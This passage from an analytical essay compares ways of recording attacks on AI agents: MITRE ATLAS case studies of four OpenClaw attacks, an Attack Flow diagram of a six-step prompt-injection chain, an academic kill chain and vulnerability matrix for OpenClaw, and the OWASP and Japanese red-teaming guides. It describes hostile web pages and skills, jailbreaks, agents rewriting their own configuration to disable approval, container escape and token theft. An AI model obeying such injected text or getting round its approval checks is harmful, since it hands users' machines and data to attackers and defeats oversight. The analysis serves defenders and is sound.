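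The number of cases doubled in less than a year, but MITRE and its partner companies also put more effort into collecting them, so the increase doesn't show that attacks doubled. Cunningham and Dotter credit one joint project, which began in 2024, with more than 20 new cases and more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques.

### Four attacks on OpenClaw

OpenClaw, formerly called ClawdBot, is an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own devices and reach through services such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It can make decisions and complete tasks without constant supervision, often with access to its user's files, passwords and accounts. Users can extend it with "skills", packages that other people write and share through a registry called ClawdHub.

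On 9 February 2026, MITRE (2026) published an investigation of four attacks on OpenClaw from the previous 15 days.

| Case | Entry point | Weakness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AML.CS0048, 25 January | Control pages that owners had left open to the internet | Outsiders could read stored credentials and give the agent orders | Access to connected applications, and full control inside the agent's container |
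| AML.CS0049, 26 January | A hostile skill in the public registry | Skills run with all of the agent's privileges | The attacker's code runs on the user's computer |
| AML.CS0050, 1 February | A link to a hostile web page | The agent's local server accepted changes to its settings from an outside site | Commands run directly on the user's machine |
| AML.CS0051, 3 February | A web page that the agent reads | The model mistook text from the page for its own control signals, and could run code without approval | Lasting instructions through which the attacker can send new commands |

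A container is a closed-off environment that limits which parts of the computer a program can reach. In the first case, the researcher had full control only inside the container. In the third, the attack escaped the agent's closed environment, so the attacker could reach the rest of the machine. Recording both outcomes as "code execution" would hide this difference.

Security researchers carried out all four attacks. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) loosely calls them incidents, though the word "exercise" appears in some of the case records.

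The evidence also differs from case to case. In the first, the researcher found hundreds of exposed control pages, so real users were already at risk. The second was a proof of concept. MITRE reports that the hostile skill reached more than 4,000 downloads in an hour, but also that the researchers exploited flaws in the registry to create false trust in the skill. The figure may therefore reflect an inflated counter more than it reflects actual users, so it is not a reliable count of victims.

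MITRE argues that the most dangerous attacks on such systems may be abuses of trust, configuration and autonomy rather than "low-level bugs alone". In three of the cases, which fit this view, the exposed control pages, the hostile skill and the hostile web page made the agent use abilities it was supposed to have. The one-click attack fits less well, because it began with a conventional web flaw that lets one site send requests to another in the user's name. It is also the only case for which MITRE's investigation gives a number from CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Users can fix that flaw by installing a corrected version, but no single update would remove the trust problems behind the other three.

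### The search for shared steps

MITRE combined the attack paths it had identified into one graph and looked for recurring techniques. The most common were direct and indirect prompt injection, tool calls by the agent, and changes to the agent's configuration. Sundar calls these "chokepoint techniques" that attackers rely on. If several attacks depend on the same step, one good defence at that step could interfere with all of them.

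But a step can be common without being necessary. MITRE's summary of the one-click attack doesn't mention prompt injection, so a company that stopped every prompt injection might still be vulnerable to that attack. The investigation shows only which techniques came up most often. To find a chokepoint, an analyst would have to show that every path to a given harm includes the same step.

The sample is also small, with only four cases, all involving one product over ten days. Prompt injection and tool calls would probably be common in any collection of attacks on agents, since outsiders usually influence a model through prompt injection and agents act through tool calls. The configuration changes are a less obvious result. In the one-click attack, such a change could turn off user confirmation of actions, and in the last case it made the attacker's instructions permanent. This suggests that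 developers should prevent an agent, and any code it runs, from changing the agent's own settings.

MITRE's table of techniques, weaknesses and defences marks that technique "Still Under Investigation" instead of listing a mitigation. Malicious links and escaping to the host machine are marked the same way. Some of the table's entries appear below in shortened form.

| Technique and tactic | Weakness in OpenClaw | Maturity | Mitigation |
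|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised AI software (initial access) | Skills have the agent's full privileges and can write to its memory | Realized | Limit the permissions of tools |
| Context poisoning (persistence) | Memory holds web text, user commands and skill output without marking which to trust | Demonstrated | Protect memory, keep logs, separate the agent's components |
| Escape to host (privilege escalation) | Commands can run outside the agent's closed environment | Demonstrated | Under investigation |
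| Modify agent configuration (defense evasion) | Hostile content can turn off the agent's security features | Demonstrated | Under investigation |
| Exfiltration through a tool (exfiltration) | The agent needs no approval to send data out | Realized | Human approval, and limits on tools when the agent handles untrusted data |

Several of these weaknesses are specific enough for an engineer to act on, for example by labeling the source of each memory, unlike Microsoft's general statement that models struggle to separate instructions from data. Other entries are less helpful. MITRE uses the same wording for three separate techniques, saying that web search results, messages and skills "inject instructions that the agent executes". This describes the attack more than the property of OpenClaw that allowed it.

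MITRE proposes using maturity "as a proxy for real-world likelihood". This is a reasonable first way to sort a long list, because a technique that criminals have used deserves attention before one that has worked only in a laboratory. It helps much less with the techniques in the table, because most are "demonstrated" and none is merely "feasible".

### The seven new techniques

According to MITRE, the investigation uncovered seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw". This claim is hard to check because MITRE does not mark which of the table's 14 entries are new, and some entries cover several sub-techniques. At least five entries match techniques that MITRE had already added in September 2025, including context poisoning, changes to an agent's configuration and exfiltration through an agent's tools.

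"Unique" is also hard to reconcile with MITRE's next finding, that people had demonstrated or used all of the techniques elsewhere. MITRE may mean that it had to add or adapt seven entries before it could describe these attacks. That would be useful to know, because it would mean the existing catalogue did not fully cover a widely used agent. But it would be little evidence that OpenClaw has problems other agents lack. Most of the weaknesses in the table, such as tools with too many permissions and memory that mixes trusted and untrusted text, could easily occur in other products.

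### What a diagram adds to a list

An ATLAS case study numbers the steps of an attack in order, but it doesn't necessarily show which earlier step made a later one possible. *Attack Flow* (Cunningham and Robbins, 2026) gives the example of an investigator who has evidence of a break-in, exploration of the network, a move to a second machine and a theft of data. A list of those four techniques doesn't show what enabled each step or where a defender could have interrupted the attack.

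Attack Flow is a format for recording those connections. MITRE develops it through its Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre that works with member companies. A flow consists mainly of three kinds of block, which the analyst connects with arrows:

- Actions are things the attacker does, each with a tactic and a technique where one fits.
- Conditions are facts that must be true before the attack can continue.
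- Operators join several paths, for example when the attacker needs two things at once or can use either of two routes.

A list of techniques for the attack on the email assistant would contain an indirect prompt injection, a tool call and an exfiltration of data. A flow could also show that the attack depends on the employee asking for a summary and on the assistant being able to email any address without confirmation. If the assistant can't do that, the path stops there or branches to some other harm, such as a malicious link in the summary.

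Both conditions are useful to the company because the first shows what the victim has to do, which Microsoft's record has no field for, and the second is something an engineer can change. A flow can also show that a failed attempt led the attacker to try something else. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Overview* of the project mentions recovery from failure among the things analysts can learn from sequences. Kill chains generally leave this out because they show the stages an attack passed through, not the routes the attacker abandoned.

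Red teams are among the intended users. They can plan a test from sequences that real attackers have used, then give the defenders a flow of their own actions. The Center considers a flow "a very precise way to communicate" in purple team exercises, in which attackers and defenders work together. It does not compare flows with written reports, so it is unclear how much the diagram helps defenders understand an attack.

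### The HiddenLayer attack as a flow

The last of the four OpenClaw cases is available as a flow: Oeltjenbruns, in *OpenClaw Command & Control via Prompt Injection*, drew it in April 2026. The original research is HiddenLayer's *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw*. The central part of the flow has six actions:

1. Initial access, by drive-by compromise: the user asks for a summary of a web page, and the agent retrieves hostile instructions along with it.
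2. Execution, by indirect prompt injection: the model follows those instructions.
3. Privilege escalation, by jailbreak: the instructions overcome the model's safety training.
4. Execution, by tool call: the agent runs the attacker's code.
5. Persistence, by a change to the agent's configuration: the code adds the attacker's instructions to those the agent always receives.
6. Execution, by direct prompt injection: the next time the user talks to the agent, it follows the added instructions.

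The attacker can then send new commands from a remote server. MITRE mentions no stolen data in its summary, so the outcome at this stage is control over the agent.

The flow makes the tool call a separate step, while many other structures merge it with the model's changed behaviour or with the final harm. The separate step shows that the attack needed both a model that obeyed the page and an agent that could run code without asking. If the agent had required approval at step 4, the injection would still have succeeded, but the attacker would have had much more difficulty making it permanent.

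The arrows also show which earlier steps an action depends on. Two arrows lead into the first of these six actions from earlier parts of the flow, whereas a numbered list can place only one step immediately before it. A reader of the full 18-step record would have to infer from the descriptions which preparations the web page depended on.

Some of the labels can mislead. Step 6 is labeled "direct" prompt injection, which most readers would take to mean that the attacker is the user, as NIST defines it. But in this step the user is the victim and has typed nothing hostile. A product team that saw only the label might conclude that an attacker needs access to the chat, when the attacker only needed the agent to read a web page.

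Step 5 shows why a report should give the tactic along with the technique. Oeltjenbruns places the change to the agent's configuration under persistence, while the table in MITRE's investigation lists the same technique under defense evasion. Both are sensible, because an attacker can change the settings to stay in the system or to turn off a safeguard. Two red teams could therefore report the same technique for different purposes, and a search by technique alone would not distinguish them.

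Attack Flow also has fields for an analyst's confidence in each action and for the action's start and end times. These fields are all empty for the six actions above. Times would have been especially useful for step 6, which happens only when the user next talks to the agent. That could be seconds or days later, and defenders might be able to use the delay to find and remove the added instructions.

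### Version 4 of Attack Flow

The July 2025 version mainly improved how people view and share flows. *Vizualize, Understand, and Share with Attack Flow 3* (Haase, Carenzo and colleagues, 2025) describes new visualisations, interactive flows that people can embed in a web page, and guides for particular jobs, including red teaming.

The most relevant addition for AI red teams in version 4, from 30 July 2026, is support for ATLAS alongside ATT&CK. Analysts could already enter ATLAS numbers by hand, as in the OpenClaw flow, but now they can choose the framework in the tool, see its tactics and techniques, and get a warning if they use one from a framework they haven't selected. Attacks on agents often combine steps from both catalogues. The one-click attack, for instance, uses a conventional web flaw to change an agent's settings and then runs commands on the user's machine.

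The new version can also use AI to draft a flow from a document, a web page or plain text. A second tool, the Technique Inference Engine, suggests techniques that often occur with those already in the flow. Cunningham and Robbins expect analysts to check the results against the source material. They say the software saves significant time, but they do not report how much time it saves or how often the drafts are wrong.

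If a red team accepts a suggested step that it never carried out, the flow will describe a more complete attack than the one it tested. A list of likely missing steps may show an investigator of a real break-in where to look next, because the evidence has gaps, but a red team already knows what it did. The announcement describes the suggestions as ATT&CK techniques, so they may also be less useful for the parts of an attack that involve a model.

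Analysts can now tag each part of a flow to record, for example, whether anyone detected the step and whether engineers have fixed the weakness. The tool can also attach mitigations and detection methods from ATT&CK. Microsoft's five-part record has no place for a fix or its status, so a completed flow can be more useful once the product team starts work. However, the tags are optional and each team defines its own, so "validated" may refer to different checks at different companies.

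Other additions help analysts publish flows. An analyst can mark how widely a flow may be shared, and the marking stays on exported images. A simplified view shows only actions, conditions and operators, for readers who don't need every detail. A red team still has to remove sensitive procedures itself, because an action's description can contain enough detail for someone to repeat it.

### Shared numbers and files that software can read

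The main advantage of ATLAS is that it gives people in different companies the same identifiers. AML.T0053 means a tool call by an AI agent in any report. Case numbers similarly show when two accounts describe the same attack. AML.CS0048 is titled with the name ClawdBot in the case record, while MITRE's investigation uses the name OpenClaw, but the number links the two.

MITRE publishes the tactics, techniques, mitigations and cases in one data file. The ATLAS website checks every uploaded case against a fixed format, according to Ecosyste.ms' *ATLAS tactics, techniques, and case studies data*, which reproduces MITRE's documentation. The data is also available in STIX, a common format for sharing attack information. An analyst can therefore write a short program to find every case in which an attacker used a particular technique, which would be impossible with the free text in Microsoft's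 procedure field.

Software can check that a step has a valid label, but not that the label is right. Step 6 of the HiddenLayer flow, for example, would pass such a check because its "direct" injection label has a valid number, even if the label is wrong. MITRE publishes definitions of its techniques to help analysts choose, but the OpenClaw material reports no test of whether two people would map the same attack the same way. The lack of such a test was also a problem with the 36 cases of Brodt and colleagues.

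### The work of mapping an attack

Describing an attack in this much detail takes time. The HiddenLayer flow contains more than 60 blocks and connecting lines. The effort may be worthwhile for a new type of attack that many companies will study, but a red team with dozens of minor findings probably couldn't draw a flow for each. It could give a short list of ATLAS techniques for most findings and draw a flow only where the connections between steps affect the fix.

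Technique names also change. In September 2025, MITRE renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation", which suits current products better but makes older reports harder to search by name. MITRE reports that ATT&CK added its own AI techniques in October 2026, so a red team may find a suitable label in both ATLAS and ATT&CK.

Frequent releases clearly help, since the old schedule would have been too slow for OpenClaw. MITRE published its investigation six days after the date of the last case. Publishing that quickly also left the report with missing mitigations and an unexplained count of seven techniques. Some of the labels and advice in such an early report will probably change.

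### How attacks get into the collection

MITRE relies largely on others to report attacks to it. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) describes an AI incident reporting system that the Center set up with about 15 organisations, including Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and HiddenLayer. Anyone can also submit a case through the ATLAS website.

These contributors know a lot about attacks on AI, and several have seen them firsthand. They also have reasons to report some attacks and not others. A security company gains publicity from a striking demonstration against a popular product, while the victim of a real theft may prefer to keep quiet. MITRE offers protected or anonymous reporting to reduce this problem, but readers can't tell from the public cases how many victims still don't report attacks.

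Contributors also influence the vocabulary of ATLAS. MITRE developed the September 2025 agent techniques with Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents and maintains its own list of attacks on them. The collaboration gave ATLAS detailed terms for agents fairly early, but the categories partly reflect what one company had studied.

ATLAS probably favours unusual attacks as well. In its 2023 description, MITRE invites people to report "unique" real-world attacks, and it explains what makes each OpenClaw case unique in the case's summary. This is a good way to build a catalogue of techniques, because a tenth example of the same attack would add little, but it makes the collection a poor guide to how often attacks happen. A company could find 20 cases of one technique in ATLAS and two of another, yet face far more attempts of the second kind.

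The same selection affects the maturity levels. If criminals use a technique and no victim reports it, ATLAS may still list it as "demonstrated" or even "feasible". A red team can treat "realized" as evidence that someone has used the technique in a real attack, but a lower level isn't evidence that nobody has.

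## An academic six-stage chain for the OpenClaw agent

MITRE studied four attacks on OpenClaw, the open-source personal assistant, to find techniques that many attacks share. *A Systematic Taxonomy of Security Vulnerabilities in the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) instead classifies 190 OpenClaw security advisories, which are public notices describing a vulnerability and usually its fix. The three researchers, at Texas A&M University, wanted to find the design faults behind many vulnerabilities. They organised the results with a six-stage kill chain and a matrix that sets the stages against the parts of the system.

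### The six stages

1. Initial access: hostile content enters the system, for example through a message, a skill or a settings file.
2. Context manipulation: the attacker corrupts what the model reads, so that it produces the output the attacker wants.
3. Execution: the agent makes tool calls it would not otherwise make.
4. Credential access: the attacker obtains passwords or tokens that give more access than the agent had.
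5. Privilege escalation: the attacker gains more power, often by rewriting the rules on what the agent may run.
6. Impact: the attacker achieves the objective, such as running code on the user's machine, stealing data or leaving a backdoor.

All the stage names except context manipulation come from ATT&CK, but some meanings have changed. Exfiltration and persistence, which are separate tactics in ATT&CK, both fall under impact here, so a finding labelled only "impact" could mean a stolen file, a lasting backdoor or both.

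### The case for context manipulation

In a conventional break-in, the attacker has to run code or get past a control. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that neither is necessary if the attacker controls what an agent's model treats as true, because the agent will then misuse its own tools. The software that checks the agent's commands cannot distinguish a tool call prompted by an outsider from an ordinary one. The researchers conclude that such checks alone cannot deal with this stage, since the manipulation happens before the check.

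The best example is a malicious skill from OpenClaw's public registry that posed as a tool for financial data. Its instructions led the agent to tell users that they first had to install another program, which was malware. The agent didn't need to make a harmful tool call, so OpenClaw's command rules had nothing to block. Without a stage for context manipulation, a record of this attack would show the downloaded skill and the infected computer, but not why the user trusted the program.

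The abstract describes the malware as running "entirely within the LLM context", but in the detailed account, the user runs it on their own machine. A product team would need to know about this step, because a clear warning before installation might still stop the attack.

Suwansathit and colleagues also say that context manipulation has no equivalent in ATT&CK. That was fair to say of ATT&CK's tactics when they wrote, but they do not compare their chain with ATLAS, which already had names for the same events. ATLAS lists prompt injection under execution and the poisoning of an agent's memory under persistence. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) puts the jailbreak in the HiddenLayer attack under defense evasion. The new stage therefore mostly groups known techniques, and it resembles NVIDIA's hijack stage.

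ATT&CK has also come closer to covering the subject. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense published a technique description that mentions prompt injections hidden in emails and documents. But MITRE announced no new tactic alongside the AI techniques of October 2026, so the claim probably still holds for tactics.

The grouping clearly shows that the attacker changed the model's behaviour, but not how long the change lasted. An instruction that affects one conversation and an instruction in permanent memory both count as context manipulation, whereas ATLAS gives the second a persistence label.

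### A matrix of system parts and stages

The matrix has ten rows for parts of the system and six columns for stages. A mark means an attacker could exploit that part at that stage. Suwansathit and colleagues marked 26 of the 60 cells.

One marked cell is in the row for messaging channels and the column for initial access. OpenClaw lets its owner list the people who may send it messages. In 13 advisories, the software identified senders by names they can change rather than by their permanent account numbers, so a stranger could pass as an approved contact. A maintainer can see from the row that the flaw is in the code that connects OpenClaw to services such as Telegram, and from the column that it matters at the start of an attack, before the model has read anything.

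Another marked cell pairs the container boundary with privilege escalation. OpenClaw passed settings to its container software without checking them, so an attacker who could influence those settings could get the agent out of its container and reach the rest of the machine. The flaw matters later in an attack because it is of little use to an attacker who doesn't yet influence the agent. The maintainers fixed it by adding a module that checks the settings.

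The rows are useful here because the stage name alone would not distinguish this flaw from others. OpenClaw's exec policy engine, which decides whether a command may run without approval, is also marked under privilege escalation. Its faults mostly came from misjudging what a command would do, so checking the container's settings would not fix them.

Some of the matrix's empty cells look wrong, however. Messaging channels have no mark under credential access, but the paper describes channel software that wrote login tokens to its logs. The gateway, which authenticates and routes connections, has no mark under initial access, though the exposed control pages in MITRE's first case presumably belong there.

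The marks also do not distinguish observed weaknesses from predicted ones. Eight of the 26 marks are in two rows, one for the link to the model's provider and one for communication between agents. Suwansathit and colleagues include these rows as possible future threats and say that no advisory covers either. But they later describe an advisory about messages between agent sessions, in which the receiving agent treated another agent's message as if the user had written it. This advisory seems to belong in the second row.

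### The 190 advisories

The sample is every advisory filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 25 February 2026. The first 73 came from a coordinated audit, and another 117 followed in eight days while the maintainers were still fixing problems from the first group. The researchers assigned each advisory to a part of the system. For representative cases, they compared the code before and after the fix to find the cause. They do not report whether a second person would have classified the advisories the same way.

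| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories |
|---|---|
| Exec policy engine | 46 |
| Gateway | 40 |
| Messaging channels | 35 |
| Files and processes | 30 |
| Container boundary | 17 |
| Browser tools | 10 |
| Plugins and skills | 7 |
| Model's context | 5 |

Taking every advisory gives a much firmer basis than MITRE's four cases for deciding which parts of OpenClaw need work, and it keeps researchers from choosing attacks that suit their framework. But a large count does not necessarily mean many independent faults. Suwansathit and colleagues trace the 46 advisories on the exec policy engine largely to one assumption, that software can safely judge a command from its text.

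The counts are also hard to combine with the matrix, which has no rows for files and processes or for browser tools. The detailed analysis covers both under tool dispatch, the part that turns the model's decisions into actions. It puts the container advisories there too, although containers have their own row. A maintainer therefore cannot tell how many advisories support each mark.

Some of the paper's figures and claims conflict. The conclusion gives 470 advisories instead of 190, possibly because of a later update. The paper gives both five and six advisories for the model's context. It also describes a container flaw as the only critical one but later mentions a critical flaw in plugin installation. These conflicts don't change which parts had the most advisories, but small differences between the counts mean little.

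The model's context has the fewest advisories, even though the researchers call context manipulation the defining feature of attacks on agents. The project's reporting rules may partly explain this. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* treats prompt injection as out of scope for vulnerability reports unless it gets past another security boundary. If the same rule applied in February, researchers had little reason to file an advisory for an attack that only manipulated the model. Exposure to the public internet is also out of scope, which could keep attacks like MITRE's first case out of the sample.

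### Three weaknesses in one attack

Suwansathit and colleagues combine three weaknesses in the gateway and the software that runs commands on the user's machine. Two of them let an outsider choose which server OpenClaw connected to, and OpenClaw sent that server the gateway's login token. With the token, the attacker could act as an authorised operator and use the third weakness to rewrite the list of commands that need no approval. The attacker's code could then run on the machine.

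Each weakness had a moderate or high severity rating on its own, but together they could give an attacker control of the computer. Someone who rated them separately could easily have postponed a fix that would have interrupted the attack. The researchers attribute the problem to the design, in which each component enforced trust separately and none checked the whole path from the model's tool call to the command on the machine.

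The researchers call this a complete path, but it starts with a tool call that already serves the attacker. None of the three weaknesses involves how the attacker influenced the model. A complete description would also include the hostile message, web page or skill that did so, so the account lacks the first two of the paper's own stages. The researchers inferred the path from the fixes and do not report running the whole attack, so there is no success rate.

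The abstract also describes this attack using Lockheed Martin's stages of delivery, exploitation, and command and control, instead of the six new stages. Readers have to work out which of the six the paper's main example fits.

### Two accounts of OpenClaw

MITRE's one-click attack is the closest match to this example. In the table, the academic account's labels follow the paper's stage definitions, and MITRE's labels come from the ATLAS case record.

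| Event | Suwansathit and colleagues | MITRE's one-click case |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the attack | A tool call that serves the attacker | The victim opens a link (execution) |
| Manipulation of the model | Assumed, but not described | None |
| Login token reaches the attacker | Credential access | Credential access |
| Attacker changes the approval rules | Privilege escalation | Defense evasion |
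| Agent leaves its container | Not part of this attack | Privilege escalation |
| Commands run on the user's machine | Impact | Execution |

Both accounts include the stolen token, the changed approval rules and the final commands, but only the token has the same label in both. A search for "privilege escalation" would find the changed rules in one account and the container escape in the other.

The one-click case also weakens Suwansathit and colleagues' broader claim that any system with a language model between input and action exhibits context manipulation. MITRE lists nine steps for this attack, and none of them manipulates the model, because the attacker sends commands directly to the gateway. A red team that expected a context manipulation stage in every attack on an agent might record a manipulation that never happened.

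The two stolen tokens may not come from the same weakness, though a reader could easily conclude that they do. For the token theft, Suwansathit and colleagues cite a code change and an advisory with a shortened number, GHSA-g8p2. The full number belongs to the one-click vulnerability, according to GCVE's *OpenClaw/Clawdbot has 1-Click RCE via Authentication Token Exfiltration From gatewayUrl* (2026). But GitLab's *CVE-2026-26322* (2026) links the code change to a separate advisory, about an agent tool that accepted almost any gateway address.

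Both weaknesses let an outsider decide where OpenClaw connects, but the attacks begin differently. GitLab describes the one-click version as starting when the victim follows a link or visits a malicious site, while the other requires influence over the agent's tool call. The weaknesses have separate CVE numbers, and a user who installed only the first fix could still have had the second weakness.

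A reader could not have learned this from the stage names, because both thefts count as credential access, or from the matrix, because both would probably go in the gateway's row. The reader needs the full advisory number, the code change and a third source. The academic paper gives no CVE numbers.

Each account also covers material the other lacks. The academic paper covers the messaging channels and the many ways around the command rules. MITRE records persistence and command and control in the HiddenLayer attack. The six stages don't include a separate stage for either, so both would have to go under context manipulation or impact.

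Both accounts include a malicious skill, but MITRE's was a harmless demonstration that only contacted the researcher's server and displayed a warning, while the academics' contained real malware. According to the ATLAS record, MITRE's example ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, although the skill came from OpenClaw's registry. The user confirmed the command after mistaking the researcher's web address for the registry's. MITRE's example is therefore good evidence about the registry and user trust, but weaker evidence about OpenClaw's own controls. Both accounts still identify much the same weakness, that an agent trusts a stranger's skill too much.

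### A chain for one product

The academic chain suits OpenClaw well because its rows correspond to components that the maintainers can fix. Another agent may have no messaging channels, gateway or skill registry. A red team could reuse the six stages for such an agent, but it would have to replace many of the rows, and its matrix would no longer match OpenClaw's.

Suwansathit and colleagues present OpenClaw as representative of personal AI agents, but they apply the chain only to OpenClaw. Their results therefore cannot show whether the same stages would suit other agents, or whether those agents have weaknesses in similar places. An unusually large share of advisories on command rules might be typical of agents, or it might just result from how OpenClaw's developers wrote that component.

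OpenClaw's maintainers record location differently. They organise their threat model by ATLAS tactics, and each entry under *Defense evasion (AML.TA0007)* also lists the affected components, current mitigations and remaining risk. The threat model therefore shows where a weakness lies and when it matters in an attack, using technique numbers that red teams also use for other products.

Even with a shared vocabulary, though, the same step can get different labels. OpenClaw describes a short attack chain in which an attacker injects a prompt, bypasses command approval, and then runs commands on the machine. OpenClaw classifies the bypass as execution, while MITRE classifies switching off approvals as defense evasion, and the bypass counts as privilege escalation under the academics' definition. Someone searching by tactic for attacks on OpenClaw's approval system would have to look under all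 three.

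## What red-team guides require in the written report

A red-team guide covers more than the attack itself, which kill chains and catalogues such as ATLAS describe. It covers the whole test, from the decision to hold one to the check on the repairs, including what the team should write down. OWASP, a non-profit that offers free guidance on software security, and the Japan AI Safety Institute have each published a guide that covers the written report in some detail.

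### OWASP's eight phases

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* came out on 20 October 2026. Its forerunner was the Gen AI Red Teaming Guide, which OWASP (2025) announced in January of that year. The new manual covers models, applications and agents, and it divides a test into eight phases:

1. Planning and scoping: the team sets its objectives and the rules of the test.
2. Reconnaissance and fingerprinting: testers study the target's design, behaviour and defences, for example to work out which family of models it uses.
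3. Surface mapping: they chart every point where someone could reach or influence the system.
4. Exploitation: they attack it.
5. Persistence and escalation: they examine whether a compromise can outlast one chat session, and whether an attacker could push the system into restricted actions.
6. Post-exploitation and impact: they measure the consequences.
7. Evaluation and reporting: they score the results and write them up for different readers.
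8. Post-engagement and remediation: they help the defenders detect the attacks that worked and test for them again.

NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described the phases in this much detail in July, when a draft was open for public comment. OWASP's summary of the finished manual lists the same phases in the same order, although OWASP may have changed details of the text. According to NeuralTrust, the draft had these requirements for findings:

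| Part of a finding | Requirement in the draft |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Measured results, such as the attack's success rate |
| Reproducibility | Scoring that still works after a model update |
| Severity | A rating on one consistent risk scale |
| Impact | The data exposed, and how far the harm extends |
| Remediation | A means of detecting each confirmed attack, and an automatic test that repeats it |

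The last two rows go further than Microsoft's five fields, which don't include a repair. NeuralTrust's requirement for evidence is weaker. It lists several measures but no logs, screenshots or records of tool calls, and readers can't check a success rate without the runs used to calculate it.

One of the measures is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of success, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. An attack that works 5% of the time therefore has a 64% chance of working at least once in 20 attempts, so two reports could correctly list different success rates for the same attack.

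### Phases of a test and stages of an attack

Four words in OWASP's list also appear as stages in kill chains, with different meanings.

| Word | In OWASP's test | In a kill chain |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Testers study the target | For NVIDIA, the attacker maps the system; for Brodt and colleagues, the injected instructions make the model reveal what it can reach |
| Exploitation | Testers try out attacks | For Lockheed Martin, the attacker's code runs |
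| Persistence | Testers examine whether a compromise could last | The attacker's influence does last |
| Impact | Testers measure the consequences | The harm happens |

Testers complete a phase when they have done the work, even if the attack never reaches the corresponding stage. Suppose a team spends two days trying to plant lasting instructions in an assistant's memory, and fails. It has completed the persistence phase, but the attack has not reached the persistence stage. A product manager who reads "persistence: complete" in the report could think that someone had compromised the memory.

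The number of phases is also unrelated to the number of stages in the attack, because planning, reporting and remediation have no counterpart in an attack. A team could go through all eight phases on the email assistant and find an attack with only two stages, the hostile message and the forwarding of private mail.

Reconnaissance is the easiest of the four to confuse, because testers often know things that an attacker would have to discover. The Japanese guide distinguishes between black-box tests, in which testers have no prior knowledge of the system's internal structure, white-box tests, in which they have sufficient knowledge of it, and grey-box tests, which fall in between. Testers who were given a diagram of the system might finish reconnaissance in an hour, but that doesn't show that an outsider could learn the same facts. The finding should therefore state what the testers knew at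 the start.

### The Japanese guide's fifteen steps

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) covers systems that include a language model. The institute prepared the first version in September 2024. For version 1.10, dated 31 March 2025, it tested a system that uses retrieval and added what it learned. The guide groups its fifteen steps into three processes.

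| Process | Steps |
|---|---|
| Planning and preparation | 1. Decide to launch a red team. 2. Arrange the budget, staff and any outside testers. 3. Plan the test. 4. Prepare the environment. 5. Agree whom to tell if something goes wrong. |
| Planning and conducting attacks | 6. Develop risk scenarios. 7. Develop attack scenarios. 8. Carry them out. 9. Keep records. 10. Close temporary accounts and restore any relaxed defences. |
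| Reporting and improvement | 11. Analyse the results. 12. Write the results report and have others check it. 13. Write the final report. 14. Draw up and carry out an improvement plan. 15. Follow up on the improvements. |

All fifteen steps are parts of a test, not stages of an attack. Testers should set out the order of events in an attack in the procedure they write for step 8, which the institute wants to be structured and reproducible. The results report must give the attack's preconditions and its route into the system, but the institute doesn't prescribe stage names, so a team could use the stages of any kill chain.

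### From a risk to a repair plan

An annex from the Japan AI Safety Institute gives seven risk scenarios for a sample system, a chatbot that answers employees' questions from internal business documents. Five concern people who misuse the chatbot or its documents. The other two include accidents, such as an administrator uploading a document that the chatbot's users should not see. Scenario R-2, about false data in the document database, shows how the steps connect.

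1. Risk scenario: someone puts false data into the database, and the chatbot gives employees wrong answers. The attacker could be an employee with the right to add documents, or a manager who abuses the right to approve them. The victims could be new staff who rely on the database, or executives who make decisions for the whole company. The company could end up with bad decisions and breaches of its legal duties.
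2. Rating: the attack is moderately feasible, because the attacker needs access to the update process and some technical knowledge. Its effect on the system would be high. The overall risk is high, so the team includes it in the test.
3. Attack scenario: the testers decide which environment to attack, where to enter and which techniques to combine. For this risk, the way in would presumably be the process for adding documents.
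4. Result: they run the procedure several times, because one run may fail where a later one succeeds. They keep logs, and when an attack works they capture the chatbot's output and anything that shows how far the effect reached.
5. Reports: the red team sets out what happened. The people responsible for the chatbot then assess what it would mean for the business.
6. Improvement plan: those people choose measures and put them in order of urgency and risk. The plan can combine emergency, provisional and lasting measures, and it can change working practices as well as software. A company facing R-2 might, for instance, tighten its approval of new documents while engineers build a better check.

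Each item covers a different aspect of the same risk, and the scenario number lets a reader follow that risk across documents. None of the six items contains the attacker's text.

The sample also shows why a report should list what the team left out. Scenario R-5 concerns employees who use the chatbot to read documents they have no right to see. The sample sheet lists its feasibility as low, because nobody manages access rights in that environment, and the team postpones it. The institute asks for a list of scenarios in the results report. Without one, a reader who saw no finding about access rights might assume the chatbot had passed.

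### How the annex rates severity

The annex's method scores feasibility and impact from 1 to 3 each and adds the two scores. A total of 5 or 6 is a high risk, which requires action in the current system. A total of 3 or 4 is a medium risk, and the company may wait until it next replaces the system. A total of 2 requires no action. The institute offers this method only as an example, and organisations can use their own.

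The method is easy to apply, and the annex defines the levels concretely. An attack has high feasibility if it needs no special technical knowledge and works with common tools. Impact is high if, for example, the whole system stops or confidential information leaks directly. But "partial information leakage" is a medium impact, so one person could rate the theft of a few confidential emails as high and another as medium.

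A larger problem is that feasibility depends on the skill and access an attacker needs, and barely reflects how often the attack works. An attack that any employee could try would rate higher than one that requires rare expertise, even if the first succeeded once in a thousand attempts and the second succeeded every time. The team assigns these ratings before the test, and the annex suggests that it can use the same measures in the final report. By then the team has success rates, and it should use them to revise the ratings.

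Adding the points also hides differences between attacks. An easy attack that exposes non-confidential information and a very difficult attack that leaks confidential information both score 4. A report can avoid this by giving both ratings along with the total.

Scale AI, a company that tests models, uses two scores for a different purpose. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) recommends scoring the user's request separately from the model's response. It covers people who use a model to attack others, so the scores don't transfer directly to an attack on an email assistant. The same separation would still have helped with Microsoft's records, where an impact entry could describe either what the red team achieved or what an attacker might achieve.

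### A results report and a final report

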